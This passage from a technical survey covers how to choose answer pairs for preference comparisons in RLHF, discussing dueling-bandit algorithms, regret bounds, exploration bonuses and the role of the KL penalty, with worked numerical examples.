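Answers with unusual features have large widths, whether they are interesting or garbled. Suppose a pool contains three independent kinds of feature difference, all equally long and evenly matched, and one kind occurs in only one prompt out of 100,000. The greatest-width rule divides its labels about equally among the three kinds, so if it has 9,000 labels, it uses about 3,000 on a single prompt that hardly affects the average gap. Optimal designs that minimise the greatest width have the same fault, because they also protect against the worst case.

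A developer can first remove garbled answers from the pool, or weight each prompt by how often users are likely to send something similar. Asghari and colleagues consider only answers the current policy generates, which excludes most nonsense but also good answers the policy never gives. They choose only answers and leave the choice of prompts to future work.

Uncertainty-based selection can also send annotators the pairs they are least able to judge. Das and colleagues note that a large amount of noisy or ambiguous data can make the final policy worse, and that clean labels often require expert annotators. Suppose a careful reader would prefer the better of two long proofs 73% of the time, corresponding to a reward difference of 1. If half the annotators guess at random, the better proof wins only about 62% of comparisons, and the fitted difference falls to 0.47. More labels of the same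 kind would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong value. Neither large experiment could reveal this problem, because the labels came from GPT-4 scores in the UltraFeedback experiment and from a reward model in DeepMind's.

The remaining difficulty is the computation needed to score candidates. The original UltraFeedback has about 256,000 answers. If the features are fixed, the developer can run the language model over the answers once and store the results. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change with every update. Choosing 6,400 pairs in batches of eight could then take up to 800 passes over the pool, or about 205 million evaluations to select 12,800 answers. Selection added only 33 seconds to Li and colleagues' one-pass Llama run, which is far too little time for repeated passes of this kind.

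Larger batches require fewer rounds of labeling but can contain many near-copies, since the second most uncertain pair often resembles the most uncertain one. The learner can avoid this by adding each chosen pair to the matrix, using the predicted slope, before picking the next. It doesn't need to wait for the annotators' labels, because they affect the matrix only through the estimate of θ.

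## Choosing answers for live users while learning from them

A learner serving live users must choose two answers to each request as it arrives. Both count towards regret, and comparing two identical answers teaches it nothing, so the methods for this stage choose answers that are both likely to be good but differ in features whose weights are still uncertain.

### From fixed options to prompts with features

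The dueling bandit problem that Yue and colleagues described in 2012 has no prompts, and the learner repeatedly compares pairs from the same K options. If the best option would beat the two shown with probabilities p and q, the loss for that round is (p + q − 1)/2. Each option needs its own comparisons, which is feasible for a few search-engine rankings but not for every answer to every prompt.

*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020), an early version of a paper that Saha published in 2021, represents each answer by a list of features and assumes that the reward is linear in them. A comparison on one prompt therefore gives information about many others. The paper measures regret as the loss in reward instead of the loss in win probability. Because it restricts rewards to a narrow range, the loss in probability is always between about 9% and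 50% of the loss in reward, so both versions of regret grow at the same rate.

Li and colleagues kept Saha's way of choosing the pair but combined it with their one-pass estimate θ_t and the slope-weighted matrix H_t. When a prompt arrives, the learner does the following:

1. It keeps each answer a that could still be the best one, which means that for every other answer b, (φ(a) − φ(b))·θ_t + β_t‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖_{H_t⁻¹} ≥ 0. The answers that pass form the promising set.
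2. It shows the two answers in the promising set with the greatest width between them.

An answer stays in the promising set if its estimated reward trails each rival's by no more than the margin of error on the difference. Theorists call this optimism because uncertainty counts in an answer's favor. If only one answer remains in the set, the learner shows it twice.

### Three answers under the training and deployment rules

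Suppose the estimate is (1, 0), the matrix has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and the radius is 1. A prompt has three answers with features A = (1.0, 0), B = (0.9, 0.6) and C = (0.2, −0.6), so their estimated rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Pair | Width | Average loss if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The training rule picks B and C, the pair with the widest margin of error. The deployment rule drops C because its estimated reward is 0.8 below A's, and the margin of error on that difference is only 0.31. It keeps B, which trails A by 0.1 with a margin of 0.30, so the user sees A and B.

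Comparing B with C gives about 3.6 times as much information about the second feature as comparing A with B, but a user shown B and C loses nine times as much reward. Suppose the prompt keeps coming up while the estimate and the radius stay the same. Annotators comparing B with C would determine the second weight precisely enough to rule out B after about 124 labels. Users comparing A with B would need about 357 rounds to do the same and would lose 18 units of reward in total. If users compared B with C for 124 rounds instead, they would lose 56 units.

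### Proving the regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, regret under the deployment rule is at most of order d√(κT), ignoring logarithms. The proof assumes that the confidence set contains the true weights in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Every estimated reward difference is then within its margin of error of the true difference, where the margin is β_t times the width. Let a* be the best answer to the prompt in round t, a_t and b_t the answers shown, and z_t the feature difference between a_t and b_t.

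1. The learner never drops a*. No rival has a higher true reward, so the estimate can put a rival ahead of a* by at most the margin of error.
2. Because a_t is in the promising set, its estimated reward is below that of a* by at most the margin for that pair. The true difference can exceed the estimate by the same margin again. The loss from a_t is therefore at most 2β_t times the width between a_t and a*, and the same argument applies to b_t.
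3. All three answers are in the promising set, and a_t and b_t are the widest pair in it. Neither of the widths in step 2 can exceed ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}, so the average loss for the round is at most 2β_t‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}.
4. Regret is therefore at most 2β_T Σ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}. As in active training, the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum to order √(κdT). Since β_T is of order √d, the result is d√(κT).

In the example, step 3 gives an upper bound of 0.60 on the average loss. The true value can't exceed 0.20, because the reward difference between A and B lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so the bound is at least three times too large even in this simple case.

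The proof assumes nothing about where the prompts come from, so the bound holds if users send them in any order or change their interests over time. Saha and Gopalan, by contrast, assumed that each round's set of answers is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They needed this for an initial phase in which the learner shows random pairs until the data cover every direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, this phase takes at least about d³/2 rounds, times a constant the theorem doesn't specify. For d = 4,096 features, d³/2 is about 34 billion. Li and colleagues avoid the random phase by adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix.

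The bound on Saha and Gopalan's algorithm is of order κd√T, which is larger than the newer bound by a factor of √κ, or 13 when κ is 172. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound guarantees an average loss per round below 1 after about 500 billion rounds, and the newer one after 2.9 billion. These figures compare only the algorithms' guarantees, as with the estimators.

Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm works in stages, removing weak answers as its measurements become more precise. Its regret is of order √(dT log K), close to their lower bound of √(dT). With 64 candidate answers and 4,096 features, this is about 31 times smaller than d√T. But if K counts every possible text, log K grows with answer length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the advantage disappears for answers longer than about 356 tokens. In their experiments, the simpler algorithm often did better anyway.

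### Why κ may matter less after release

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) removes the factor √κ, which Li and colleagues thought was unavoidable, from the main term of the regret bound. κ reflects lopsided comparisons, whose outcomes are nearly certain, and a learner with low regret rarely makes them. As the learner improves, both answers approach the best one, so the difference in their rewards approaches zero, where the logistic curve is steepest. The proof of the d√(κT) bound doesn't account for this and treats every comparison as if it were lopsided.

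The main term in the new bound depends on the slope of the curve at the optimal choice, and κ appears only in a separate term that grows more slowly with T. That term could still dominate for a long time, since κ exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5.

This argument does not apply to the greatest-width rule for training. That rule may keep choosing pairs in which one answer is almost certain to be preferred, because nobody has to be satisfied with the answers. Near-certain preferences may therefore slow learning more before release than after it.

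The algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues chooses both answers in one step. For each pair, it adds the two estimated rewards and a measure of uncertainty about their difference, then shows the pair with the highest total. In the example this again gives A and B. The method also works for rewards that aren't linear, but it refits the reward by maximum likelihood in every round and has to consider every reward function that remains plausible. It therefore lacks the constant computation per round that Li and colleagues wanted for deployment.

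All of these results assume that a hidden reward explains people's choices. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, instead allowed each pair of answers its own preference probability, as long as the probabilities belong to a known class of functions. If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer to measure regret against. They therefore compared the learner's answers with whichever answer would most often beat them, and achieved the optimal regret rate for this stricter measure. Their algorithm is efficient given a good method for least-squares prediction.

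### Showing the best estimate first

With 64 candidate answers, the promising-set rule has to consider up to 2,016 pairs. In *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), Verma and colleagues reduced this to 63 by always showing the answer with the highest estimated reward, a_t. For the other slot they chose an answer optimistically. With a linear reward, that means the answer b with the largest value of

φ(b)·θ_t + β_t‖φ(b) − φ(a_t)‖_{H_t⁻¹}.

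The formula weighs the estimated reward of b against its distance from a_t. The revised version of Li and colleagues' paper reportedly uses this kind of rule instead of the promising set.

The regret bound is of the same order. Under this formula the best answer a* scores no higher than b_t, so its true reward exceeds that of a_t by at most the margin of error for the pair shown. By a similar argument, it exceeds that of b_t by at most twice that margin. The average loss over the two answers is therefore at most 1.5 margins, compared with 2 for the promising set.

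Both rules select A and B in the example, but the rule that uses the promising set is more sensitive to the radius. At a radius of 3, the margin on C grows to 0.93 and C re-enters the set, so the user sees B and C and the average loss rises to 0.45. A learner that shows its best estimate first still picks A and B at that radius, and would not replace B with C until the radius reached about 68.

This difference matters because nobody knows the right radius for a language model. The explicit radius from the one-pass proof is far too large to be informative at realistic sample sizes. With that radius, the promising set would contain every candidate, and users would see the widest pair, as annotators do in training. Data carried over from training can narrow the margins before the first user arrives, but not nearly enough to prevent this. As with pessimism, the developer has to tune the radius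 by experiment and give up the guarantee.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the margin of error with random draws. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights, draws one set of weights from it, and picks the answer that would be best if those weights were correct. In the simplest version for duels, it draws twice, picks an answer for each draw, and shows the user both.

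In the example, suppose the distribution is normal, centred on (1, 0), with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. A draw then favours A about 62.5% of the time, B 37% and C 0.5%. The user sees A with B in 46% of rounds and a pair including C in 1%. In the remaining 53%, both picks are the same answer, so the learner gets no information. The average loss is 0.041, a little below the 0.05 of the promising-set rule. In 14% of all rounds, the user gets B twice, a loss of 0.1. Redrawing until the two picks differ would prevent these repeats.

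In 2024 Li, Zhao and Gu proposed a method for linear rewards based on Feel-Good Thompson sampling. This variant of Thompson sampling encourages exploration by making the learner more likely to draw weights under which some answer has a high reward. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the method's regret bound as κd√T, the same order as for Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm.

Sampling is attractive for language models mainly because an ensemble or an epistemic network already supplies different reward functions. A learner can draw two of them and score each candidate with both, without a matrix or a radius. But every draw will repeat any mistake that all the members share.

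### A simulated deployment

Li and colleagues tested their deployment method with prompts from UltraFeedback, split into 20 chunks that arrived in sequence. The policy, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion parameters and generated 64 answers to each prompt using different random seeds. Each selection method then chose answers to form preference pairs. An eight-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, stood in for the users. After every chunk, the new pairs were used to update both the learned reward model and the policy.

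One baseline picked answers at random, and another, Best-Two, picked the two with the highest predicted rewards. Best-Two is the more useful comparison because, like the promising-set method, it tries to show good answers, but it ignores uncertainty. Li and colleagues also ran DPO repeatedly on the incoming data, starting from a policy trained on 400 samples. DPO collected more total reward than the random baseline but less than the promising-set method. The one-pass estimate gave win rates competitive with those of a refitted estimate. Li and colleagues concluded that their strategy explored enough to keep improving the model.

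This is some evidence that the whole cycle of answering, comparing and updating can work, but it is weaker evidence for the selection rule. As in the training experiments, the researchers approximated uncertainty by rejection sampling, so the learner did not compute the promising set from a confidence radius. The policy also changed after every chunk, whereas the theory takes the available answers as given. A better total could therefore come from better training pairs for the policy, better choices among its answers, or both.

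The simulation also measured total reward, which is enough to rank the methods. Their regret can't be computed, because nobody knows the best possible answer to each prompt. All the answers came from one small model, so every method may have stayed far from the best possible answers.

The results also can't show how users would respond, because the feedback came from a reward model. It compares every pair it receives, applies a fixed standard, has none of the biases of real feedback, and continues to give feedback after a bad answer. The learner updated only 20 times during the run, so the experiment provides little evidence about a service that learns after each conversation, where keeping the computation per update constant is most valuable.

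### Searching only a sample of answers

The promising-set rule searches all possible answers to a prompt, but a language model can produce far too many to list. In practice the learner samples a few dozen and applies the rule to those. If the policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including at least one. If it gives one only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to 6%.

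The proof fails at step 1 when the sample does not contain the best answer. The learner can still do well relative to the best candidate in the sample, but its regret also includes the gap between that candidate and the best answer. Unless the policy improves, this gap is the same on average in every round, so total regret grows in proportion to T however well the learner chooses.

Generating 64 answers also takes 32 times as much computation as generating only the two that the user will see, and the user has to wait for the longest one to finish unless the service cuts it off. A developer may accept this in training, where no user is waiting, but a live service would probably generate far fewer candidates or reserve the larger search for a small share of its prompts.

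### Asking only when unsure

The regret formula leaves out the time users spend reading. Two long answers take about twice as long to read as one, even if both are excellent. Showing the best answer twice counts as zero regret, but it would be more sensible to show it once. This suggests giving most users a single answer and asking for a comparison only when the result would be informative.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses a learner that does nearly this. In each round, the learner picks a comparison answer at random, then chooses as its main answer the one with the highest optimistic reward relative to it. If the width of the pair is below a threshold, the learner shows both answers without asking for feedback. Otherwise, it redraws its main answer from the current policy, asks the user which of the two is better, and updates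 its estimate.

Ji and colleagues' guarantee depends on Δ, the smallest positive difference in reward between the best answer and any other, over all prompts. They set the threshold to about Δ/√d. The radius is of order √d, so once a pair's width is below the threshold, its margin of error is smaller than Δ. Any answer that might be the best must then be the best, so regret comes only from rounds in which the learner asks for feedback. The width in each of these rounds is above Δ/√d, so there are only about d²/Δ² of them, by the elliptical potential lemma. Regret over n such rounds is of the usual order d√n, which comes to d²/Δ when n is about d²/Δ². Neither the number of requests for feedback nor the regret grows with the number of users.

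Sekhari and colleagues studied the same question in 2023. According to Ji and colleagues, that earlier method needs about A³d²/Δ² requests for feedback, where A is the number of possible answers and d is the number of features. For 64 candidate answers, A³ is about 262,000, so removing this factor matters a great deal for language models. The remaining d²/Δ² is still large, at about 1.7 billion requests for 4,096 features and Δ = 0.1.

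A language model may also have no useful Δ. Two answers that differ by one slightly awkward word might differ in reward by 0.001, which would raise the number of requests to about 17 trillion. Ji and colleagues assume Δ is known in advance, and suggest trying several values if it is not. A researcher can rerun an experiment on a stored dataset with each value, but a live service would have to test the values on different groups of users.

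Their regret counts only the main answer, so it leaves out the loss from the comparison answer. In the earlier example, a comparison answer chosen at random from A, B and C would lose 0.3 on average in every round. The service could avoid most of this loss by showing the random answer only when it asks for feedback. Even then, an answer drawn uniformly from all possible texts would be gibberish, so a practical version would have to draw the comparison answer from the policy.

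Ji and colleagues built a practical version, based on DPO, which uses a label only when the model is uncertain and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. They tested it on the language model Zephyr-7B-beta with a stored dataset. The method used about half as many labels as standard DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of public benchmarks, which shows that many labels in that dataset were unnecessary. The test did not involve users, and training on confident predictions could reinforce the errors for which user corrections are most needed.

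A threshold on uncertainty still has an advantage over asking a fixed share of users. In the earlier example, about 357 comparisons of A and B are enough to rule out B. A service that asks on 1% of visits would need about 35,700 visits to the same prompt to collect them. If B is the better answer, nearly everyone receives the worse one in the meantime. With a threshold on the width, the service would ask on each of the first 357 visits and then stop.

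## When sampling from the current model explores enough

Developers usually draw prompts at random, sample answers from the current policy, and rely on the randomness of that sampling for all exploration. Few compute a width before deciding which answers to compare. Some theorists think random sampling finds rare good answers too slowly, so they add an exploration bonus. Since 2025, others have proved that a KL penalty can make the bonus unnecessary because it keeps the policy's answers varied.

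### The case for a bonus

The iterative method that Xiong and colleagues studied in 2024 explores deliberately, drawing one answer from the current policy and the other from a second policy built to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. Wu and colleagues credit it with the first efficiency guarantee for the KL-regularised objective, but the number of comparisons it needs for a gap of ε grows like 1/ε², the same rate as without the KL penalty. The second policy is also hard to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it, for example by sampling several answers and keeping the best.

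XPO and VPO, two methods from 2024, put the exploration into DPO's training objective instead. They start from optimism: among the reward functions that fit the comparisons, the learner prefers one under which some policy would do very well. It therefore maximises

L(r) + α·J*(r),

where L(r) is the log-likelihood of the comparisons, J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective if r is the true reward, and α sets the strength of the bonus.

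To turn J* into a bonus on the policy, recall that the best policy π for a reward r satisfies

r(x,a) = (1/η) log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + c(x),

where 1/η is the KL coefficient and c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this into the regularised objective gives J*(r) = E[c(x)]. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learner is free to choose a zero point. If it gives the reference policy's answers an average reward of 0 on every prompt, averaging the formula over those answers yields

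c(x) = (1/η)·KL(π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)).

The bonus therefore grows as the policy takes probability away from answers that the reference policy commonly gives. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time. A policy that gives the first answer 90% of the time and one that gives it 10% of the time both earn a bonus of 0.51α/η, so the choice between them depends on the comparison data. If the reference policy rarely gives an answer and nobody has compared it, L(r) does not hold its probability down, so the bonus tends to move probability towards it. The same lack of constraint lets DPO drift towards untested answers when it trains on a stored dataset, but here the next round of comparisons can correct the mistake.

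XPO and VPO differ in which policy's answers set the zero point. SELM, from the same year, also adds an optimistic term to DPO.

### Rewards with a wide range

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the regret bounds for the earlier bonuses contain a factor exponential in the range of the rewards. Like the non-linearity coefficient κ, this factor arises because near-certain preferences reveal little about the size of a reward difference.

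In 2025, Chen and colleagues avoided this factor with a method called POPO, whose bound is on preference regret. Preference regret is the difference between how often the best policy's answer would beat a partner answer and how often the learner's answer does. If the partner answer has a reward of 0, giving an answer with a reward of 5 instead of 6 loses a whole unit of reward but adds only 0.4 percentage points of preference regret. The bound improves because the measure is more lenient, so the learner may not find the better answer any sooner. Preference regret is especially lenient when the partner is weak, since almost any answer beats it.

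DEPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also uses preference regret but makes the bonus depend on past comparisons. For an answer a from the policy and a partner b, the bonus is the average of

σ(estimated reward difference + margin of error),

where the margin is a confidence radius times the width of the pair. This is the highest plausible chance that a beats b. If two answers both look level with their partner, but one has a margin of 0.1 and the other a margin of 1, their bonuses are 0.52 and 0.73. The policy gains by giving the less tested answer more often.

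DEPO's own regret bound also contains the exponential factor, because the margin comes from a confidence bound on the reward difference. Apart from that factor, the exploration term is of order d√T. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for diverse data, in which this term becomes √(dT/γ) plus a part that does not grow with T, where γ is the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction. √(dT/γ) is no smaller than d√T, though they present the result as an improvement. Their feature differences have length at most 1, so the average squared differences along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. γ is therefore at most 1/d, which makes √(dT/γ) at least d√T.

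The implementation also differs from the theory. It computes the bonus on stored pairs to avoid sampling fresh answers, and it scales the margins so that a typical one is about 0.02. A shift of 0.02 changes the slope of the logistic function by at most about 2%, so the width hardly affects the update for most pairs.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On prompts from AlpacaEval, repeated DPO with no bonus raised the win rate from 78.1% after the first round to 91.2% after the third. After the third round, XPO reached 91.6%, POPO 92.4% and DEPO 92.8%, with error margins between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Sampling from the current policy produced most of the improvement. DEPO's lead over repeated DPO was larger on medium-difficulty programming problems, with 18.8% solved compared with 14.5%,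 but that test has no error margins. Much of the gain in DeepMind's experiment also came without choosing informative pairs.

### How the KL penalty keeps the policy exploring

Without a KL penalty, if a few unlucky comparisons make the better answer look worse, a greedy learner can stop giving that answer and never discover the mistake. A KL-regularised policy can't drop an answer completely, because it only reweights the reference policy's probabilities.

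The algorithm of Wu and colleagues relies on sampling from the current policy to explore enough. In each round it draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then refits the reward by maximum likelihood. It then switches to the policy that would be best if the new estimate were correct, without computing a margin of error.

Their theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and a true reward that belongs to a known list of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret over T rounds is at most of order

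e^η · dim · log(NT/δ).

The eluder dimension, dim, limits how often a new comparison can still be uncertain for a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For linear rewards it is about d times a logarithm of T. The proof has four main steps:

1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy the learner might use gives each answer at least e^(−η) and at most e^η times as often as the reference policy does.
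2. A policy built on a wrong reward loses at most η times the average squared error in that reward. The objective is smooth and flat at its maximum, so a small error costs only its square.
3. This average is over answers from a policy between the learner's and the optimal one. Step 1 allows the proof to replace it with an average over the answers the learner actually collects, at the cost of a factor exponential in η.
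4. Squared uncertainties on the collected pairs add up to only about a logarithm of T.

The last step resembles the elliptical potential lemma. The √T is absent because the penalty makes the loss in a round depend on the squared uncertainty, instead of being proportional to the uncertainty itself.

Wu and colleagues prove the same rate for general preferences, which don't have to come from a hidden reward. In this setting, regret depends on how well the policy does against its strongest opponent. In simulations with six possible answers, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic methods. But they set η to 1, which makes e^η only about 2.7, so they didn't test a weak penalty.

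*Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler problem with numerical ratings and no prompts. The learner tries to match a target distribution that favours high-reward options, as a KL-regularised policy does. If it tries each option once and then samples greedily, its cumulative KL distance from the target grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, T. Trying each option about log T times first reduces this growth to logarithmic factors. Making the reward estimates optimistic, or even pessimistic, leaves the guarantee nearly unchanged.

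This result depends on measuring the learner's error by KL distance. If the error is total variation instead (the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner's distribution and the target give to any event), the same algorithm's cumulative error grows like √T, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. KL distance is small when the probabilities are slightly wrong because it is roughly the square of that difference.

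### Two answers under three penalties

Suppose a prompt has two answers with rewards 1.0 and 0.8, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The regularised optimum gives the better answer with probability σ(0.2η). The last two columns below assume that both answers in each comparison come from this policy:

| η | KL coefficient | Better answer given | Lasting loss per prompt | Rounds with two different answers | Rounds for 390 useful comparisons |
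|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55.0% | 0.090 | 49.5% | 790 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 88.1% | 0.024 | 21.0% | 1,860 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.000009 | 0.009% | 4.3 million |

Even after the learner knows the rewards exactly, it keeps losing reward compared with always giving the better answer. Over a million prompts, this loss comes to 90,000 units at η = 1 and about 24,000 at η = 10. Regret measured against the best answer therefore grows in proportion to T, whereas regret measured against the regularised optimum does not include this loss.

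At η = 50, the lasting loss and the exploration both almost disappear. If early bad luck reverses the sign of the estimated difference, the policy gives the worse answer nearly every time. It then takes about 11,000 rounds on average to get another comparison between different answers, and users lose about 2,200 units in total over those rounds. Wu and colleagues' version learns faster because an answer from this reference policy differs from the first answer half the time, whatever η is.

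The factor e^η in their theorem is 2.7 at η = 1, about 22,000 at η = 10 and 5 × 10²¹ at η = 50. It covers the worst case for rewards between 0 and 1, so it is very pessimistic for two answers whose rewards differ by only 0.2. But Zhang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.03 for their language model, which corresponds to η ≈ 33 and, if rewards span one unit, a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁴.

### Why near ties no longer cost √T

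The proofs that no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below about √T over T rounds, which seem to conflict with logarithmic regret, rely on near ties. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 1/√T. Even T comparisons barely show which is better, and a learner that settles on the worse one loses 1/√T in each round. With a million rounds, the difference is 0.001 and the total loss is 1,000 units.

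The regularised optimum gives two such answers almost equal probability. With η = 10 and a half-and-half reference policy, it picks the better one 50.25% of the time. A policy that ranks them the wrong way round picks the better one 49.75% of the time and loses about η/(2T) per round in the regularised objective, or about 5 units over the million rounds.

As the penalty weakens, the regularised problem turns back into the ordinary one. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove that, with suitable scaling, regret in their sampling problem approaches ordinary bandit regret as the target concentrates on the best option. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, locate the change. For η above 4 and gaps ε below 1/256, they construct problems in which every method needs a number of rounds of at least order

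min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N.

Here, N is the number of candidate reward functions that differ by more than about ε. The faster rate, η/ε, applies only when the required gap is smaller than 1/η. With η = 1,000, the penalty helps only if the learner aims for a gap below 0.001.

The exponential factor makes the proven advantage of greedy sampling start much later. At η = 10, ignoring the other constants, e^η log T falls below √T only after about 340 billion rounds. The simulations suggest that greedy sampling does far better than this bound, but they use only a few answers and strong penalties.

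### When the best answer has a clear lead

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks how soon the fitted reward ranks the true best answer first. The learner keeps sampling from its randomised policy, but Kang's measure, temperature-zero regret, counts only the loss from the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest. Even measured against the true best answer, the total regret stays below a constant that does not depend on T. With a fixed dataset generated by the reference policy, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

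This rate comes from a margin assumption, which requires the best answer to every prompt to lead all others by at least a fixed amount and so rules out near ties. Comparison with a regularised optimum can't explain the rate. The measure also leaves out the answers that users see while the learner collects feedback.

The theorem requires the margin to hold under every reward function in the class that the learner fits, as well as under the true one. Gradually changing one reward function into another with a different best answer produces a tie along the way, which violates this assumption. If the class contains all weights in a ball or a box, the margin can therefore hold only if all its reward functions have the same best answers, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes with gaps, such as a finite list of candidates.

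The constant in Kang's bound can also be very large. If the learner knows that the two answers with rewards 1.0 and 0.8 differ by 0.2, but not which is better, the formula with η = 1 limits total regret to about 1.1 million. A direct estimate, based on how often the wrong answer leads after n comparisons, gives about 20. The bound loosens quickly as the penalty weakens. If centred rewards range from −1 to 1, going from η = 1 to η = 2 multiplies it by at least about 3,000.

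Kang's simulation suggests that the theorem's conclusion may hold even when only the true reward gives the best answer a clear lead, at least in small problems. The simulation has six possible answers and 25 unknown weights, and the true reward gives the best answer a lead of at least 0.27 on every prompt. The fitted class violates the theorem's assumption because it contains a reward function that scores all answers equally. Even so, the loss from the top-ranked answer fell almost to zero within 100 rounds for η = 1, 2 and 3.

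### Penalties other than KL

The bounded probability ratio comes from the shape of the KL penalty, so a different penalty could remove the bound. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study penalties that average f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's answers, for a convex function f. Their theory requires f to become infinitely steep as the ratio approaches zero, which stops the optimal policy from giving zero probability to any of the reference policy's answers. Total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence, where f(x) = (x − 1)², don't meet this condition.

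They prove logarithmic regret for a method with an optimistic bonus. The penalty affects the bound through a constant, the largest value of 1/(x·f″(x)) over the probability ratios x that can occur. For the usual KL penalty, this expression equals 1 for every x. Adding (x − 1)² to the KL function reduces the expression to 1/(1 + 2x), which is below 1. For forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, the expression equals x, so the bound grows with the largest ratio.

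A smaller constant doesn't mean better answers, because each penalty has its own optimum. In the two-answer example with η = 10, the KL optimum gives the better answer 88% of the time, and adding the chi-squared term lowers this to 66%. This new optimum is easier to reach partly because it is closer to the reference policy.

The 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues also proposes a sampling rule that doesn't use margins of error. It samples each answer in proportion to how strongly an error in reward would change that answer's probability. Under the KL penalty, this distribution is the current policy, which supports the usual practice of sampling from that policy. But the rule samples from the current policy in at most half the rounds. In the others, it draws one answer from a version of the policy tilted towards high rewards and one from a version tilted towards low rewards. The paper proves that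 the final policy's gap shrinks like 1/T, but only in the limit of many rounds. No theorem covers purely greedy sampling under these other penalties, but it performed competitively in the paper's simulations with ten answers.

### Answers the reference policy rarely gives

The KL penalty makes exploration less necessary partly by leaving little to gain from finding rare answers. Suppose one answer to a prompt has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good one once in a million times. With η = 10, the regularised optimum gives it only 2.2% of the time. A policy that never found it would lose 0.002 per prompt in the regularised objective, although its reward would be a full unit below that of the best answer.

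With η = 20, the optimal policy gives the good answer 99.8% of the time, and missing that answer loses 0.31 per prompt. But greedy sampling that starts from the reference policy still takes about a million rounds to produce it once, so an exploration bonus could help here.

The example also explains the factor e^η. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single answer substantially affects the objective only if the reference policy gives it with probability of roughly e^(−η) or more. Sampling from the reference policy produces such an answer within about e^η rounds, which is 22,000 rounds for η = 10 and 485 million for η = 20. If the reference policy never gives an answer, no bonus can make it worthwhile, because the KL penalty for giving it is infinite.

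Shared features can shorten the search, since the learner may recognise a good kind of answer from similar ones. Zhao and colleagues measure how far the reference policy's answers support this with a coverage coefficient D. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide the squared disagreement about one answer by the average squared disagreement over the reference policy's answers. D² is the largest value this ratio can take. For linear rewards with d features, D² is at least d if some answers use every feature.

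Their learner first collects comparisons with the reference policy, then collects more with the policy fitted to them, and adds no bonus at either stage. For a gap of ε it needs a number of comparisons of order

max(η²D², η/ε) · log N.

With η = 10, D² = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are about 410,000 and 1,000, so nearly all the labels go toward coverage and few toward the final refinement. A method that required D² times η/ε labels would need about 4.1 million, before the same logarithmic factor. A reference policy with better coverage would save far more labels here than a better way of choosing answers near the end.

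Zhao and colleagues mention some practical evidence that reference policies can have good coverage. In 2023 work on open-ended conversation, choosing the best of several answers from the reference policy was competitive with a well-tuned reinforcement-learning algorithm. That test covers only tasks where good answers were already fairly common.

### One rule for both stages

With a stored dataset, Wu and colleagues use the same greedy rule. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the corresponding KL-regularised policy, with no pessimism. For a gap of ε it needs at most about

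6η·e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. C is the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair of answers and how often the data contain that pair. The four-answer dataset on which a greedy policy fails doesn't contradict this. It never includes one of the answers, so C is infinite for any reference policy that gives that answer. The first part of the formula, 6η·e^(2η+1), is about 120 for η = 1 and 79 billion for η = 10.

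So if the KL penalty is strong, the set of candidate rewards is realistic and coverage is good, a developer could use the same rule before and after release, without subtracting a margin for stored data or adding one for live users. Letting the learner choose its prompts could still help before release, because all these theorems assume that prompts arrive at random.

Wu and colleagues' regret counts only the first answer, so the deployment half of this claim needs a correction. The second answer comes from the reference policy in every round and never improves. In the two-answer example with η = 10, an answer from the reference policy scores 0.043 below the optimum on the regularised objective. If regret is averaged over both answers, the second adds about 22,000 over a million rounds, and this amount grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

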